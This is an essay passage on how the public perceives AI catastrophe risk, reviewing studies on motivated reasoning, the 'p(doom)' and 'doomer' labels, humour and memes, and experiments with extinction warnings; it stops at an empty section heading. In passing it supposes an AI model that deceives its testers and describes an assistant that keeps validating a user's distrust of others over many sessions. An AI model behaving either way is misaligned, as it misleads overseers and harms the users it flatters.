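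These experiments assume, but don't measure, participants' standing in the group. Participants answered online surveys, and none of their friends learned what they had said. The surveys also don't identify the groups that matter. Kahan, writing for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology at all. The groups that matter are the people they have ties with, and cultural or political outlook is only a rough indicator of who those people are.

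Online AI communities would be a better place to test this premise. Members see one another's posts and replies, and some work at organisations where most colleagues share the community's view. But where members admire good forecasting, someone who disagrees with the consensus and turns out to be right may gain standing. With AI catastrophe, nobody can gain standing this way until it is too late.

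The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, even if both premises are true. A person can gain standing by saying what the group says without believing it. An accelerationist with private doubts, for example, can keep mocking people who worry about AI. The argument needs the further premise that the wish to belong steers people's reasoning without their noticing, which would explain why they sincerely believe what the group says.

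### Whether better reasoners are more biased

The best-known evidence for that claim comes from a puzzle. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed people the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 107 of the 128 who didn't use it improved (84%), compared with 223 of the 298 who did (75%). Participants who looked only at the largest number, 223, could wrongly conclude that the cream works. Those who scored high on a numeracy test were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as the results of a study of gun control. On this version, the numerate participants did better than the rest only when the right answer suited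 their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most politically divided.

If this effect is real, it is a problem for AI discussion, much of which takes place among people who are good with numbers. They would be especially good at explaining away whatever their own side found unwelcome.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the motivated numeracy effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. The failures include *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), in which Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning in general but no greater bias among the numerate. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, the answers of 1,114 Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

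The count lists a debatable case as a failure. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), a Western European study of 746 people, reported reproducing the effect, but without greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Calling it a failure seems fair, since that greater polarisation is the part that matters for the theory.

Kahan objected to this use of the word. In an email exchange in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he says that Ballarini and Sloman used a different design and a smaller sample, with a different spread of numeracy and political views. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) adds that their study was mainly testing a way to reduce bias. These are good objections. The theory predicts that the difference between friendly and unfriendly answers will be larger for some people than for others, and a small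 sample can easily miss such a pattern.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address the objections. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original sample, from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They kept the original numbers and presented them as results about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

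People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original finding, although the reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

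There is good evidence that people misread data in their own side's favour, but poor evidence that clever people do it more. This weakens part of the Zika paper, which argues against a simpler explanation, that people save effort by following their side's advocates. It does so partly because the most scientifically capable participants were the most biased, a result that now needs its own replication.

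### The same evidence, different starting points

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) make a deeper criticism of what all these experiments measure, arguing that the usual designs change more than a person's motives. Reversing a study's conclusion makes it less welcome to one side, but also less consistent with what that side already believes. Changing which party endorses a claim also changes how believable it is to someone who trusts one party's judgement more. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), they similarly argue that earlier studies often failed to separate group identity from prior factual beliefs.

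Suppose two people read that an AI model deceived its testers. One starts out 60% confident that advanced AI will escape human control, and the other 5%. They agree that such a report is four times as likely if AI is on course to escape control as it would be otherwise. By Bayes' rule, both should multiply their odds by four:

- 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 6 to 1, or 86%.
- 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or 17%.

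Both readers became more worried, and neither was defending a group identity, yet the gap between them grew from 55 points to about 68. A researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that the report had polarised them. If the second reader also distrusted the testers because their earlier warnings had seemed overblown, that reader's worry would rise even less and the gap would be wider.

Tappin, who discussed these problems on the podcast episode *How does your identity influence what you believe*, has also tested how people respond to arguments that their own leaders reject. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand gave 4,531 Americans arguments about 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports that the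 leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but that the arguments worked about as well on people who were told their leader disagreed as on those who weren't. People seemed to treat their leader's view as one more piece of information and still consider the arguments.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people resist whatever threatens their group. It doesn't rule the idea out, since the experiment measured opinions on policy, and beliefs about a danger may behave differently. In the nanotechnology experiment, the two types moved in opposite directions after reading the same text, unlike the two readers of the AI report. But they could have done so without resisting a threat to their group. The text contained one paragraph of benefits and one of risks, and a person who has long distrusted industry may find the risks more credible.

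The most useful evidence comes from the critics' own replication. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what participants already believed about the topic, the effect of identity (the advantage for politically welcome answers) fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Some of the remaining identity effect could still reflect prior beliefs that the researchers measured imperfectly.

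Someone on Kahan's side could add that people got many of their prior beliefs from their group, so removing those beliefs from the comparison also removes much of the group's influence. That seems right, but it changes the theory, because a community could then shape its members' beliefs just by deciding what they read, even if they had no desire to fit in. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook et al., 2021) used the pandemic as a natural experiment, since similar countries faced the same virus with much less political conflict than the United States. It suggests that Americans' divisions may owe more to different sources of information than to identity. An online forum, where members choose which posts rise to the top, can supply them with a very particular selection of information for years.

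### What this predicts for AI

The nanotechnology and Zika papers lead to different forecasts about AI. If balanced information is enough to divide people, ordinary news coverage should already be making hierarchical individualists less worried about AI risk and egalitarian communitarians more worried. If people divide only when positions become hostile markers of group identity, the public should stay fairly united until warning about AI or dismissing the risk marks someone as a member of a side, and then divide quickly. The second forecast fits the history of nanotechnology, which people learned about without ever fighting over it.

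Some online communities already use labels that signal which side a person is on. "Doomer", for example, is a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, and using it usually reveals a writer's side before they give any argument. The label may mean nothing to a general audience. The theory therefore allows for fierce division on X alongside broad agreement among people who never use the site.

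Cultural cognition theory is of limited help in predicting which groups will worry about AI risk. It predicts that hierarchical individualists will resist warnings that invite regulation of business, but the Zika results suggest that a different story could make them the more worried group. A warning about reckless corporations and a warning about foreign rivals would probably appeal to different people, even if both cited the same evidence of danger. The Zika results also suggest that an advocate who ties AI risk to a favourite cause would probably lose some listeners and may not gain any.

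Researchers have begun to combine party cues with attitudes to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, to test whether people would discount such information when their own party was at fault. The experiment also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should be stopped immediately. Of 1,477 people who strongly preferred the Republican Party, about 41% said yes. That is a lot of support for a drastic restriction among voters whom the theory might expect to oppose it, and it suggests that supporting a halt to AI did not yet mark someone as a Democrat.

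However, the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not which party was warning about it, and it concerned deception in elections, not human extinction. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) is more relevant to the role of political leaders, but it is a survey. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other people to want AI systems moderated, which matched what politicians in those parties had been saying. The politicians may have persuaded their supporters, or both may share the same values.

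Separating group loyalty from prior belief would take an experiment that asks for people's risk estimates beforehand, then gives everyone the same warning about AI catastrophe and changes only who endorses it. Researchers could also tell half the participants that other members of their community would see their answers. If people gave the group's answer only when they expected the group to see it, they would be protecting their standing rather than changing their minds.

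## What jokes, memes and ridicule do to a warning

The experiments on group identity used sober material, such as news stories and tables of results, but people online also post many jokes about AI catastrophe. Humour could attenuate the perceived risk, because people who have laughed at a danger feel excused from acting on it, or amplify it, because jokes reach people who would avoid a serious message. The effect may depend on the joke's purpose.

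Some jokes carry a warning. In the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. The story sounds ridiculous, which makes it easy to remember, and people who retell it usually keep the serious point that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to terrible harm. The shoggoth drawing, which spread on Twitter from the end of 2022, shows a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model, and the mask for the friendly manner its developers have trained into it.

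Other jokes relieve fear. Someone who replies "Skynet" (the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) to a video of a new robot usually isn't predicting anything. The reference turns an unfamiliar worry into a familiar story with a human hero. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) suspects that people find it a little titillating to imagine themselves as that hero, John Connor, and accuses AI safety researchers of feeling the same pleasure and denying it. Wennerberg's only evidence for the accusation is the tone of the researchers' writing.

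A joke can also mark insiders, as when people in AI circles swap their p(doom) as small talk at a party. And ridicule can lower the standing of whoever gives the warning, which is usually why people call someone a doomer. Wennerberg describes asking, at a talk for a book by the technology critic Paris Marx, why activists worried about extinction seemed so disconnected from people protesting against data centres. The audience laughed. Whether they were laughing at the activists or just at the question, they gave no argument that anyone could answer.

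### How p(doom) left the party

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes p(doom) as an inside joke that started among rationalists in the late 2000s. The earliest known use, in a LessWrong comment from May 2009, is less affectionate than an inside joke. The commenter wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suggested that scaring people was "simply good marketing". This was a precursor of the hype accusation, which holds that warnings of AI catastrophe serve to advertise AI products or to shape regulation in the industry's favour.

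The term "p(doom)" became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

By then some of the people most worried about AI wanted to drop the term. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) calls it a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs. King complains that people inside the subculture celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and that some have started quoting a high number as a sign of membership. King also recalls, but could not find, a Twitter post joking that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could now be refused entry to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". King labels the whole argument speculation, based on a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is better evidence of how people had come to feel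 about the term than of how the term affected anyone's beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes a similar complaint in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to listen, they began trading p(doom) instead. He thinks the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". One reply describes a worse habit, in which people with a high number say to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. A community that did this consistently would lose its moderates and become more alarmed, or more relaxed, without anybody changing their mind.

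Another reply defends the question, arguing that someone who works on preventing an AI takeover should have a rough idea of how likely one is, and that it would be odd never to share it. That seems right. A number can be both a sincere estimate and a sign of group membership, which is part of why readers have trouble knowing how to take it.

In September 2026 the number reached people who had never been to those parties, and Axios wrote that the public increasingly heard it "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". King had predicted that explicit probabilities would put a general audience off for good, and had recommended plain phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". The researcher who resigned from Anthropic did accuse the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". But by Axios' account the warning became far more explosive once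 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, supported it with a figure of more than 10% within a decade. This is only weak evidence against King's prediction, because the endorsement of a senior colleague may have mattered more than the figure.

Insiders' casual tone also came across badly. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger had presented possible extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid".

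### Doomers before AI

The word "doomer" predates the argument about AI. The etymologist Barry Popik found it rare before 2005, when it caught on in an online forum about peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon begin a permanent decline. On 23 February 2005 a member listed the forum's most influential posters and invited others, "just for a bit of fun", to grade them as optimists, moderates or doomers, who thought it was all over for the human race.

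Some members liked the name. In August a post titled "Being a happy doomer" argued that many thinking people were doomers because they could see it all happening. In September an entry on Urban Dictionary, the slang website, gave the example "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add." Within seven months, people were using the word as a game, a self-description and an insult. By 2011 the blogger Garth Turner was using it for people who expected house prices to collapse, and he pictured them with gold, canned tuna and ammunition.

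The history of the word "doomer" may matter for AI. Earlier doomers predicted that modern civilisation would collapse for lack of oil, so anyone who remembers them could reasonably associate the word with a failed prediction.

In AI safety circles in Berkeley, some people adopted "doomer" as a convenient name for a cluster of views, not as a slur, though they disagreed about which views it covered. On Twitter it was more often an insult, and it became one in Washington too. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sacks has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. That phrase adds an accusation of having money and an agenda to a word that meant a gloomy person on the peak-oil forum.

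Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, described the effect of the label "doomer" in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026. In her telling, the label implies someone who would have kept everyone on the farm and forbidden the Industrial Revolution. She says it has become the lowest-status label in the Valley, while founders gain status by sounding reckless, with slogans such as "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks this matters mainly because young engineers are impressionable and scarce, and fewer of them will choose to work on safety if caution looks embarrassing.

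The mechanism is plausible, and it would work even on people whose private estimate of the risk never changed. But Sun relies on conversations, many of them off the record, and does not count how many engineers chose differently. She also reports that technical safety research has lost less prestige than other cautious work, partly because pioneers such as Hinton raised the alarm. Being called a "doomer" can apparently damage a speaker's reputation without stopping concern about AI. Sun calls the word an extremely effective insult in Washington, but by March 2026 policymakers there were scrambling for ideas on AI because their constituents were worried.

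King thinks a different word would help because people react to familiar phrases more than to the ideas behind them. A commenter on King's essay replied that the belief that AI might well kill everyone is a much easier target than any term for it. The word's history gives the commenter some support. Members of the peak-oil forum chose the name themselves, but their joke still turned into mockery within months.

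Ridicule can also support a warning. Dazed reports on new insults for people who rely on chatbots for everything, such as "slopper" and "botlicker", and suggests that stigma might communicate the risks better than education would. Those risks are dependence and bad information, not extinction, but the insults still show that mockery raises or lowers perceived risk depending on whom it makes look foolish.

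### What experiments with funny messages found

The case that humour amplifies a warning is strongest for attention. Skalski et al. (2009) cite a meta-analysis by Eisend, which found that humour in advertising significantly increases attention and positive feeling. They also cite an earlier review by Weinberger and Gulas, which concluded that funny messages almost always attract attention and generally don't harm comprehension. There is also some evidence that humour increases sharing. A study in *Social Marketing Quarterly*, summarised by Social Science Space, recommends funny campaigns because people pass them on.

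People can pay attention to a message and share it without believing it. In 2007 Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne proposed that people may follow a funny message about a social issue closely and argue with it less, but then discount it as "just a joke". They also suggested that this discounting might fade sooner than the message does, in which case the joke would persuade people later. An experiment that measures persuasion only straight after the joke would miss this delayed effect.

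The most direct comparison of humour with fear concerns climate change. Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informational climate video, or a control video. The frightening and funny videos both made people more willing to take part in climate activism than the control did, but only the frightening one directly raised their perception of the risk.

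In the original experiment, humour seemed to move people to act, while fear also seemed to convince them of the danger. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same videos, the same questions and a similar sample, having registered their plan in advance. Neither video had its original overall effect. Humour's effect on perceived risk did again depend on age, with the funny video raising it only among people aged 18 to 21.9.

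Age mattered in both samples, so this effect deserves somewhat more trust than most effects confined to one age group. Those normally deserve little, because researchers who check enough groups will find one by luck. The 2022 paper suggests that the other effects may have vanished partly because the issue was moving fast. Young adults could have heard so much about climate change in the intervening years that one more video made no difference. The original results could also have been flukes, and the two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

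Neither experiment supports the claim that humour gives people an excuse not to act. The first found that the funny video made people more willing to act, and the second found no overall effect. There could still be a calming effect too small for either experiment to detect.

### Memes during the pandemic

The best test of humour as relief comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Myrick, Nabi and Eng (2022), in *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic*, ran an online experiment with 748 people. Myrick explains in The World's *Go ahead, enjoy your memes* (2022) that the team went through hundreds of real memes and had people rate how funny, cute and authentic they were. The researchers then put two sets of captions on the same images, one about the pandemic and one about other things. A comparison group saw text on plain coloured boxes.

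Memes put people in a better mood but did not, overall, reduce their anxiety or stress about COVID or make them feel more able to cope. Myrick told Penn State that lowering stress would take much more than a few cat memes.

The researchers also report that memes had an indirect benefit. Memes produced positive emotions, and people with more positive emotions felt more able to cope. Yet memes had no overall effect on coping. One possible explanation is that people who saw memes thought less about what they were looking at. In the comparison of captions, people who thought more felt more able to cope, so the shallower thinking may have offset the better mood. Or the indirect benefit may be smaller than it appears, because the experiment assigned the memes at random but not the moods, and people who cope well may cheer up more easily.

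People who saw pictures captioned with jokes about the pandemic reported less COVID stress than people who saw the same pictures with unrelated jokes. They also thought harder about the content, which suggests that joking about a danger doesn't work by helping people ignore it.

This relief may not count as attenuation. Myrick and colleagues measured stress and coping, and a person can feel calmer about a virus while still believing it is just as deadly. A Skynet joke could likewise cheer someone up without changing their estimate of the risk.

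### Weaker per reader, stronger in total

The two opposed claims partly answer different questions. One is about how a person is affected by seeing a joke instead of a serious warning, and the other is about how many people see any message at all. Both claims could be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people read a grave post about AI and 5% of them, or 50 people, come away more worried. A meme making the same point worries only 0.5% of the people who see it, a tenth of the post's rate, but it reaches 20,000 people and so worries 100, twice as many as the post.

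If the meme also leaves 1% of its readers less worried, because they conclude that the whole subject is silly, those 200 people are enough for it to attenuate perceived risk on balance. Whether the meme amplifies or attenuates perceived risk therefore depends on effects on around one reader in a hundred, which an experiment with several hundred participants is unlikely to detect. The experiments also can't test whether humour reaches people who would have avoided a serious message, because they show the joke to everyone assigned to see it instead of letting people choose what to open.

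The evidence therefore fits the claim that humor amplifies a warning by drawing attention to it and, more tentatively, by getting it shared. The discounting that Nabi and colleagues describe could explain how humor might weaken belief in a warning, but the climate experiments don't show that funny messages lower perceived risk. No replicated result shows that humor either increases or decreases people's willingness to act.

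### Why AI jokes may work differently

All of these experiments concern health, climate or advertising, and there are reasons to doubt that their results apply to AI risk. People who made COVID memes could assume that their audience knew about COVID, but someone who sees the shoggoth drawing without an explanation sees a smiling monster. The joke may be that person's introduction to AI risk, and it makes the danger look like science fiction, which is what critics such as Marx already call it.

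The funny climate video also took the same side as the frightening one. On X, by contrast, much of the humour about AI catastrophe comes from people who think the warnings are absurd, and readers often see that their friends approve of the joke. Readers then face the pressure of identity-protective cognition as well as any effect of the joke itself. Having people watch one video privately, without replies, is therefore a poor test of the effect of months of mockery.

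During the pandemic, people who felt able to cope could act on that feeling, for example by continuing to wash their hands and wear masks. Few people know of anything comparable to do about AI, so whether a joke leaves them calmer or more worried, they may laugh and do nothing else.

The largest difference may be that some people question whether AI researchers believe their own warnings. Few people who hear a climate scientist joke about rising seas have that doubt about climate scientists. Wennerberg, who accepts that the AI researchers are sincere, writes that most people who believed in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year would be out of their minds with fear, and finds the researchers' composure very strange. For a reader who expects that fear, a researcher's joke about the end of the world is another reason to doubt the researcher's sincerity.

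## Experiments with warnings about AI catastrophe

The experiments described so far were about triclosan, Zika and climate change, which serve here as stand-ins for AI. Since 2024, several teams have shown people warnings about AI itself and measured how their views changed.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

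They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about harms AI already causes (such as bias and misinformation), and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

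The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, about 6–7% of the scale's length. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The "capability" measure is vague. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but remote could give the same answer as someone who expects one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the February experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. However, the effect they describe as consistent is the one on capability.

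The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction, only the February increase was clearly significant. The only sign of crowding out was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not reappear in June. The June p-value suggests a margin of error of about 0.3, so the June estimate is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

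Longer readings about AI risk can shift broader attitudes toward AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the measure closest to catastrophe.

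The result on safety testing is less reliable than the one on society because the surveys before and after the reading asked different questions about testing. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the reading had no effect.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, with or without language that made it sound human. The humanlike version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. This is modest evidence against Kasperson and colleagues' suspicion that symbols are the most powerful way to amplify a message, at least for this kind of symbol and a single sitting.

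However, people who had read the Doomsday packet used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. A warning might therefore change how its readers describe AI to other people, even if such language has little immediate effect on those people's views.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". There is now fairly good evidence that such talk does not make individual readers care less about present harms. The extinction headlines in February even made people rate present harms slightly higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes, with suitable caution, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring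 at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

But separate ratings are a weak test of distraction, because participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The distraction claim is mostly about how much attention each danger gets, and these scales measure opinion instead.

People do sometimes treat dangers as competing for attention. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and many named climate change. For these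 people, concern about familiar problems reduced concern about extinction, rather than the reverse.

Many critics worry more about the effect of catastrophe warnings on institutions than on readers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from the UK House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a survey of newspaper readers can't show whether a ministry that hires staff to study catastrophic risk hires fewer to study discrimination.

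The institutional claim depends on several assumptions, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one by one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. This would be a distraction only if the talk caused the investment and the investment then drew effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It concedes that a warning could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down present harms. Testing this would require headlines that play down present harms, because merely omitting them is a different treatment.

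Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents leads people to overlook harms that build up slowly. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the assistant may keep validating the same account until alternatives become harder to consider.

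Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test this argument, because the harms they covered (bias, misinformation and job losses) were already familiar. A harm that never had public attention can't lose much of it. Li and colleagues don't test the argument either, but reason by analogy with social media. Slow harms may be neglected simply because they are hard to measure, as their paper explains. In that case, people would overlook them even if nobody mentioned extinction.

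### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 13-minute talk at Harvard that AI could cause human extinction. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

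*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares reused the 2023 researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each band.

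That makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. As a share of the scale, the average shift was about as large as the one five headlines produced in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, though the two questions differ.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

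| Prior familiarity with the arguments | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Of the 15 people who knew a little, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. If two people change their minds at random, both will move down a quarter of the time, so there is no good evidence here that the event reassured experts, only that it did not alarm them further.

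The pattern among everyone else is consistent with ordinary learning, since newcomers hear many arguments for the first time, while people who heard them years ago have already taken them into account. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a related pattern among 111 surveyed AI experts, the least worried of whom were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Learning these concepts may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have sought them out.

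The Harvard survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have been more willing to admit they had known little before, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

The survey has more serious limitations. The audience was self-selected, and 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice, or of sitting in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped for higher numbers. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, also had a stake in the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection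 and the social pressure, but a study by an independent team with a randomly chosen comparison group would be much more convincing.

### Whether extinction messages mobilise people

People who come to see the risk as higher may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. They come from campaign and advocacy organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously. They hope that rules prompted by immediate harms, such as compulsory safety testing, will also help prevent a catastrophe, but accept that they may not.

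They propose three psychological barriers:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. The evidence comes from research on terror management theory, including studies of cancer care and advertising.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People misjudge anything that keeps doubling, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. The evidence comes from general experiments on growth.
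- **Lack of personal reference points.** People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The evidence comes from research on memory.

All three rest on analogy. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them operates in the case of AI.

Their own examples fit poorly with the first barrier, that reminders of death put people off. They point out that searches about AI and suicide surged after news reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, even though those reports were about death. They explain the interest by how easily a parent can imagine the loss. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion, and credit its success to living memories of the Second World War. They may be right, but then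 reminders of death put people off only under some other condition, which seems to be the third barrier.

Experiments on other subjects give the third barrier mixed support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write a story about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. In one story, cuts to training grants left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, a cyberattack disabled satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing a personal one made the problem feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for policies to address the problem rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

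*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a less successful attempt with climate change. Personalised messages didn't increase support for climate policies or donations more than plain facts did, and they worked no better than messages that weren't personalised. Messages can evidently make a danger feel personal, but that doesn't reliably change what people will support or pay for.

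Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence on AI itself comes from polls, search trends and a ranking exercise. About 60% of people polled worry about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI low among important problems. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare except for a peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the suicide coverage of August 2025. These data end a year before the Anthropic researcher's resignation, and worried people might search for other terms.

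The most direct evidence comes from a ranking exercise in October 2025, in which 1,063 Americans chose which messages would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Jobs was the top-ranked theme, children also did well, and extinction ranked last, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

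This is decent evidence that a campaign with room for one message shouldn't choose extinction, but weaker evidence that extinction messages fail, because the method forces some theme to come last even if all six would persuade people. Participants didn't have to sign anything, and there was no control group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also greatly affect a theme's result. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

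### Who gives the warning

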